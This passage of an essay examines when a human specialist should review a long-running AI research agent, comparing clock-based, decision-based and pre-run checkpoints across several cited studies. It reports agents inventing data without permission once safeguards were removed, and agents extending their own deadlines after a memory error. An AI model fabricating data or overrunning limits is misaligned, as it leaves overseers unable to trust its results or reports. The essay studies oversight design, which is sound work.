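Three reviews improved the related-work sections by about a point, whenever they took place. The five schedules with reviews differ by only 0.2 points, and each score has a standard error of 0.12 to 0.18, so there is little evidence that timing affected quality. However, late reviewers had to read three and a half times as much text as early ones. Timing mattered more for the web pages, where schedules that spread reviews over the first half or more of the work clearly beat three reviews at the start or the end.

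These results support the rule less strongly than they seem to. Four of the five schedules, including the one Luo and Ding label "uniform", already have gaps that never shrink. Only the schedule with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 breaks the rule, so the best schedules were almost certain to follow it. The reviewer and the judge were also the same model working from the same hidden answer, which makes feedback look more useful than a person's advice might be. Nobody measured a human expert's time.

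### When nobody yet knows what the result should be

Luo and Ding write that their principle "applies directly" to research tasks such as designing experiments, though they leave testing this to others. This claim seems too strong for exploratory work, because the expert in their model knows from the start what the finished document should contain. She can answer any question about it at any review, even if she hasn't written it all down.

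Nobody suspected the labels on the first morning. The specialist could tell the agent to study them only after it had traced the errors to bedridden patients, so the value of a review depends on what the agent has found as well as how long it has been working.

The model also assumes that an error in one stage has no effect on what the next stage should be, and that a review removes the same share of any error. The missing patients are a counterexample, and they make an early check of the data more valuable than the model implies. Early advice on direction is less valuable than the model implies, because the specialist does not know the real question. She could reasonably check the data after three hours and leave questions of direction until the agent has found something.

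The case for bunching reviews early depends on the effort of rereading. Luo and Ding show that if every review took the same effort, the gaps between reviews should be equal or differ by at most one stage. A research log makes equal effort possible, because the specialist can read only the new entries. The model would then give her no reason to bunch her reviews, but she would still have a good reason to hold the first one soon, because mistakes compound.

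### Reviews set by decisions

A supervisor can also tie reviews to particular decisions, whenever they come up. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent for geography that works this way. It looks for ideas, gathers data, runs experiments and writes papers, and it pauses for a person at nine points.

| Checkpoint | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Interview about the topic and its limits | At the start of every run |
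| Choice of research idea | After the agent has proposed and screened ideas |
| Permission to download data | If the source needs a login or access key, or the files are very large |
| Permission to use synthetic (invented) data | Before the agent falls back on it |
| Guidance on criticism from an AI reviewer | After each round, up to four rounds |
| Help with a blocked run | If the agent cannot continue within its rules |
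| Approval of the summary of findings | Before the agent starts writing the paper |
| Approval of diagrams made from text prompts | Before the agent uses them |
| Final approval | Before submission |

No checkpoint is set by time, and several happen only if the agent runs into trouble. The checkpoint where the agent asks permission to use synthetic data shows why this can work better than a fixed timetable. An agent that cannot find real data may make some up and carry on, which changes what all its later results mean. The specialist would want to know before that happens, however long the agent has been working.

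In a study of crime in Atlanta, the agent failed to reach the city's crime records online. It reported the failure, and the researcher supplied a file of 19,494 incidents. Zhou and colleagues also ran their system without its safety software and one of its human checkpoints, and the agent invented data without permission and experimented on it. Because they removed several safeguards together and report no counts, this shows that the agent can invent data but not how often the checkpoint prevents it.

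The checkpoints missed a more ordinary fault in a study of flood risk in North Wildwood, New Jersey. The agent took its list of houses from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map that left out much of the town's housing. The agent did not notice, so the gap affected every later statistic. The researcher had stepped in about a dozen times, mostly to point the agent to code and data or to fix technical problems. The data checkpoint covers logins and large files but does not require anyone to confirm that the data are complete.

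Checkpoints of this kind depend on the agent recognising that it has reached one. Suppose the hospital agent works for three days and makes a wrong decision at a random moment. If the specialist reviews the work every 12 hours and always spots the mistake, it goes unnoticed for six hours on average. If she relies only on the agent to flag important decisions, she catches a flagged mistake immediately, but an unflagged one goes unnoticed until the end, 36 hours later on average. Relying on the agent therefore shortens the average delay only if it flags more than five out of six of its wrong decisions.

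Combining the agent's flags with a daily look makes this less demanding. An unflagged mistake then stands for 12 hours on average. If the agent flags half of its wrong decisions, this would work as well as reviewing every 12 hours, with half as many scheduled looks. She should still expect to miss some decisions, such as the one to drop the patients.

Decision reviews can also cause delays that clock reviews avoid. The agent may reach a decision while the specialist is asleep or in a clinic, and waiting could take hours. Meanwhile, it can usually keep working on something easy to undo, such as another question in the log. It should stop and wait before a step that would be hard to reverse or would change what the results mean, such as using invented data or permanently dropping a line of work.

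### Work that an interruption would change

A supervisor sometimes has to avoid reviewing work at a particular moment. In *PACE-SIMS*, Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent run an instrument that fires ions at a sample and identifies the atoms they knock off. Each measurement destroys the spot it tests, so a mistake uses up irreplaceable material.

Ievlev and colleagues hold two human reviews before the run. In one, the researcher checks that the planned measurements would answer the scientific question, and in the other, the researcher checks the machine's exact instructions and safety limits. During the run, the agent pauses after each measurement to judge it against agreed standards. It may accept the result, correct a setting and measure again at a spare spot, repeat the measurement once unchanged, or stop and call a person.

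They tested this on four thin films whose composition they hid from the agent. It took 35 measurements in 8.1 hours, rejected five, and repeated those five elsewhere. Three of the rejections led to new settings. Without them, three of the four films would have missed the required standard. When the ion source weakened, the agent called an operator, who realigned it. People attended the instrument for 40 minutes in total, and not at all during the last 6.7 hours. The agent's ranking of the films matched the hidden answer exactly.

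In this study the agent could safely pause after every measurement. Pausing would be wrong in an experiment on how atoms spread through a heated material, because the time between measurements is part of what the researcher is studying, and stopping to inspect one result would change the next. Ievlev and colleagues would let such a series run to the end and judge it as a whole. The specialist's agent can usually pause without harm because its images and patient records do not change while it waits.

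The quality standards Ievlev and colleagues set were easy to check, since a good measurement had 50 to 60 data points across the film. They say the agent made most of its decisions in this run by following rules. This is good evidence that a few careful reviews beforehand can replace hours of watching when everyone knows what a good result looks like. It is much weaker evidence that reviews beforehand would be enough for research like the hospital task, where the agent's data would have met every standard even though its research question was wrong.

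### What reviews have achieved so far

Few studies measure how useful it is for a person to review unfinished research. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, whose agents needed a person to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Collab365's *Long AI jobs still need human review checkpoints* cites this as a reason to agree, before handing over a long task, on review points and on when the agent must ask for help.

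That is sensible advice, but the figure cannot show how much the interventions helped. It covers only tasks that succeeded, and people may have stepped in just as often on those that failed. An intervention could be making a correction that saved a day's work or supplying a new password. In the three NORA studies, the researchers intervened about a dozen, seven and five times, including both kinds.

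*Argus* (2026) describes a research system in which separate AI roles manage, plan, carry out and review the work. On a software benchmark, its reviewer withheld approval on 43 of the 466 tasks it checked, and 34 of those later passed the official tests. This doesn't show that withholding approval led to the passes, because some of the 34 may have been correct already.

One of the Argus research projects had seven "no-go rollbacks", in which a failed check sent the work back to an earlier stage. The project started as a search for a better method and ended as a study of why the methods failed. The developers say this shows the system working properly, and they may be right. Failed methods can be useful to other researchers, and a system without checks could have reported one of them as a success.

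However, the developers point out that an outsider cannot easily tell a justified change of goal from an excuse. Their system therefore keeps a permanent record of each change, as the specialist's log does. It also requires evidence that the old route was closed, and approval from a role other than the one doing the work. But all of these roles run on AI models, so they may share blind spots, and this account of the system comes from its own developers.

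A NORA project on wetlands in North Dakota shows how a person's judgment can add to an agent's work. Before the experiments, the plan set a target of more than 0.40 for the main correlation. The results were 0.16 and 0.25. The agent dropped its original main claim and rebuilt the paper around three other findings, and the researcher endorsed the change. Because the target was on record, the researcher could see that the results had missed it and could judge whether the other findings deserved a paper.

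More reviews do not always help. *ControlScope* (2026) compares a single automated review of an agent's working plan with continuous review on 20 tasks. The review procedure replaced plans it judged faulty. Agents succeeded on 13 tasks with a single review (20 reviews in total) and on 14 with continuous review (294 reviews), a difference that could easily be luck. On a task that involved sorting files by date, later reviews sometimes replaced a repair that would have worked. A specialist who redirects her agent every hour could also replace plans that would have worked.

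Agents can also do research with no human review at all. In all five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and produced a draft paper after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of work. A person supplied an access key and opened the program, then gave no advice. Because agents can produce a paper without a reviewer, a finished paper is poor evidence that the work behind it is sound.

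### What a reviewer can check on the first evening

The specialist can find many of the project's faults without knowing how it will end. She can check some things from the log on the first evening, and most of these checks have a right answer.

| What to check | What the log should show | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The data | How many patients and images remain after each step, and why any are missing | 4,000 images at the start, 3,400 in the analysis and no explanation |
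| The controls | The same method on a case where the answer is known | The contrast correction also fails on images that the agent dulled itself |
| The strength of the test | The number of cases and the smallest effect the test would probably find | 320 images to look for a gain of five points |
| The reason for dropping a line | Each version tried, and the result that ended the work | "Did not help", after one version and one run |
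| The number of attempts | Every test, including failures | One success, with no record of how many tests came before it |

Many research systems do not publish this information. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 of them and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run. The specialist needs the record of what the agent did, including failed attempts, because the code shows only what the agent could have done.

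She should also be careful about letting the agent keep that record. In three of the five runs without human advice, the agent mistook an old message for a new one after condensing its memory, and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. The errors were small, but the researchers took all their times from a separate program's records. In the hospital task, a program could count the patients after each step, so the specialist would not have to rely on the agent to report that some were missing.

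These checks also suit AI reviewers, which can read every entry without tiring. The AI reviews in the shadow evaluations raised many of the right objections, but these were hard to pick out among the trivial ones. The specialist could ask a reviewing model to list the missing patients and untested controls, citing the lines of the log that show them. She should make the overall judgement herself, because AI verdicts look too generous. Three AI models gave NORA's finished reports an average of 8.2 out of 10 for rigour, while six human experts gave them 5.2.

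### Promise and importance

The experts who rated NORA's three reports did not agree with one another either. Their scores for rigour ran from 1 to 8 on the first report, 3 to 9 on the second and 2 to 8 on the third. Their scores for code quality were much closer, at 6 to 9, 5 to 8.5 and 6 to 9. Some experts were stricter than others, but that would affect both scores. Perhaps a finished report gives readers too little to judge rigour by, and they would agree more if they also had a log and a list of specific checks, but nobody has tested this.

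These experts were judging finished work. Judging the promise of unfinished work is harder because it means predicting what further work would show. Experts can get this badly wrong, as Mario Capecchi's reviewers did. A specialist who thinks the scanner is a waste of time may be right, but her opinion is a forecast. She can give it to the agent as advice, and perhaps limit how many more hours the agent spends on the scanner. She has better grounds for ending that work if a strong test has failed.

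Judging importance is different from making a forecast that later evidence could prove wrong. In the hospital task, someone has to decide whether the company wants a classifier that copies the new hospital's doctors or one that follows a common standard, and no experiment will answer that. The specialist may be able to decide in five minutes, or she may have to ask the company. An agent that decides alone could spend the remaining two days improving the wrong thing.

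In the survey by Ding and colleagues, two people coding research systems likewise agreed more often on which files a system had released than on how it checked whether its ideas were new. A reviewer with 20 minutes should therefore begin with the data and the controls, where she is most likely to be right. Then she can look for decisions that only she or the company can make, and use any remaining time to consider how promising the work seems.

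### Comparing expert hours

No study has given experts a fixed number of hours and compared different ways of using them. Such a comparison could use unpublished questions like those in the shadow evaluations. Each question would go to four specialists, who would each have four hours to reach an answer they trust.

| Group | How the specialist spends four hours |
|---|---|
| End only | Reads one final report for four hours |
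| Several runs | Reads two final reports for two hours each |
| By the clock | Takes three 20-minute looks at fixed times, then reads the final report for three hours |
| By decisions | Spends up to an hour answering the agent's questions, then reads the final report for the rest |

The organisers should record how often each group accepts correct and wrong answers, how much the computing costs, and how long specialists spend remembering where they were, since three 20-minute looks interrupt their other work three times. If looking early raised the share of correct answers from 30% to 50%, the trial would need about 90 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in a comparison of two groups. That would take 360 specialist sessions and 1,440 hours. Finding the questions would be harder, since the shadow evaluations had only two.

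A much smaller study could first test whether specialists notice faults at all. The organisers would take 100 research logs, each from the first evening of a different run, and plant one serious mistake in half of them, such as a group of missing patients. Specialists would have 20 minutes for each log, about 33 hours in total, and would not know how many were faulty. The organisers would learn how often specialists find a planted mistake, to within about 14 percentage points, and how often they raise a false alarm about a sound run.

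The same organisers could test how well specialists judge which lines of research are promising. As a funder could, they would let a copy of the agent pursue the lines that the specialists would drop. This would take computer time but hardly any more of the specialists' time.

The study of planted mistakes would also show whether the first look is worth 20 minutes. If specialists find 60% of the serious mistakes, the look reaches its one-in-12 threshold when about one run in seven contains a serious mistake. If they find only 20%, more than two runs in five would have to contain one.
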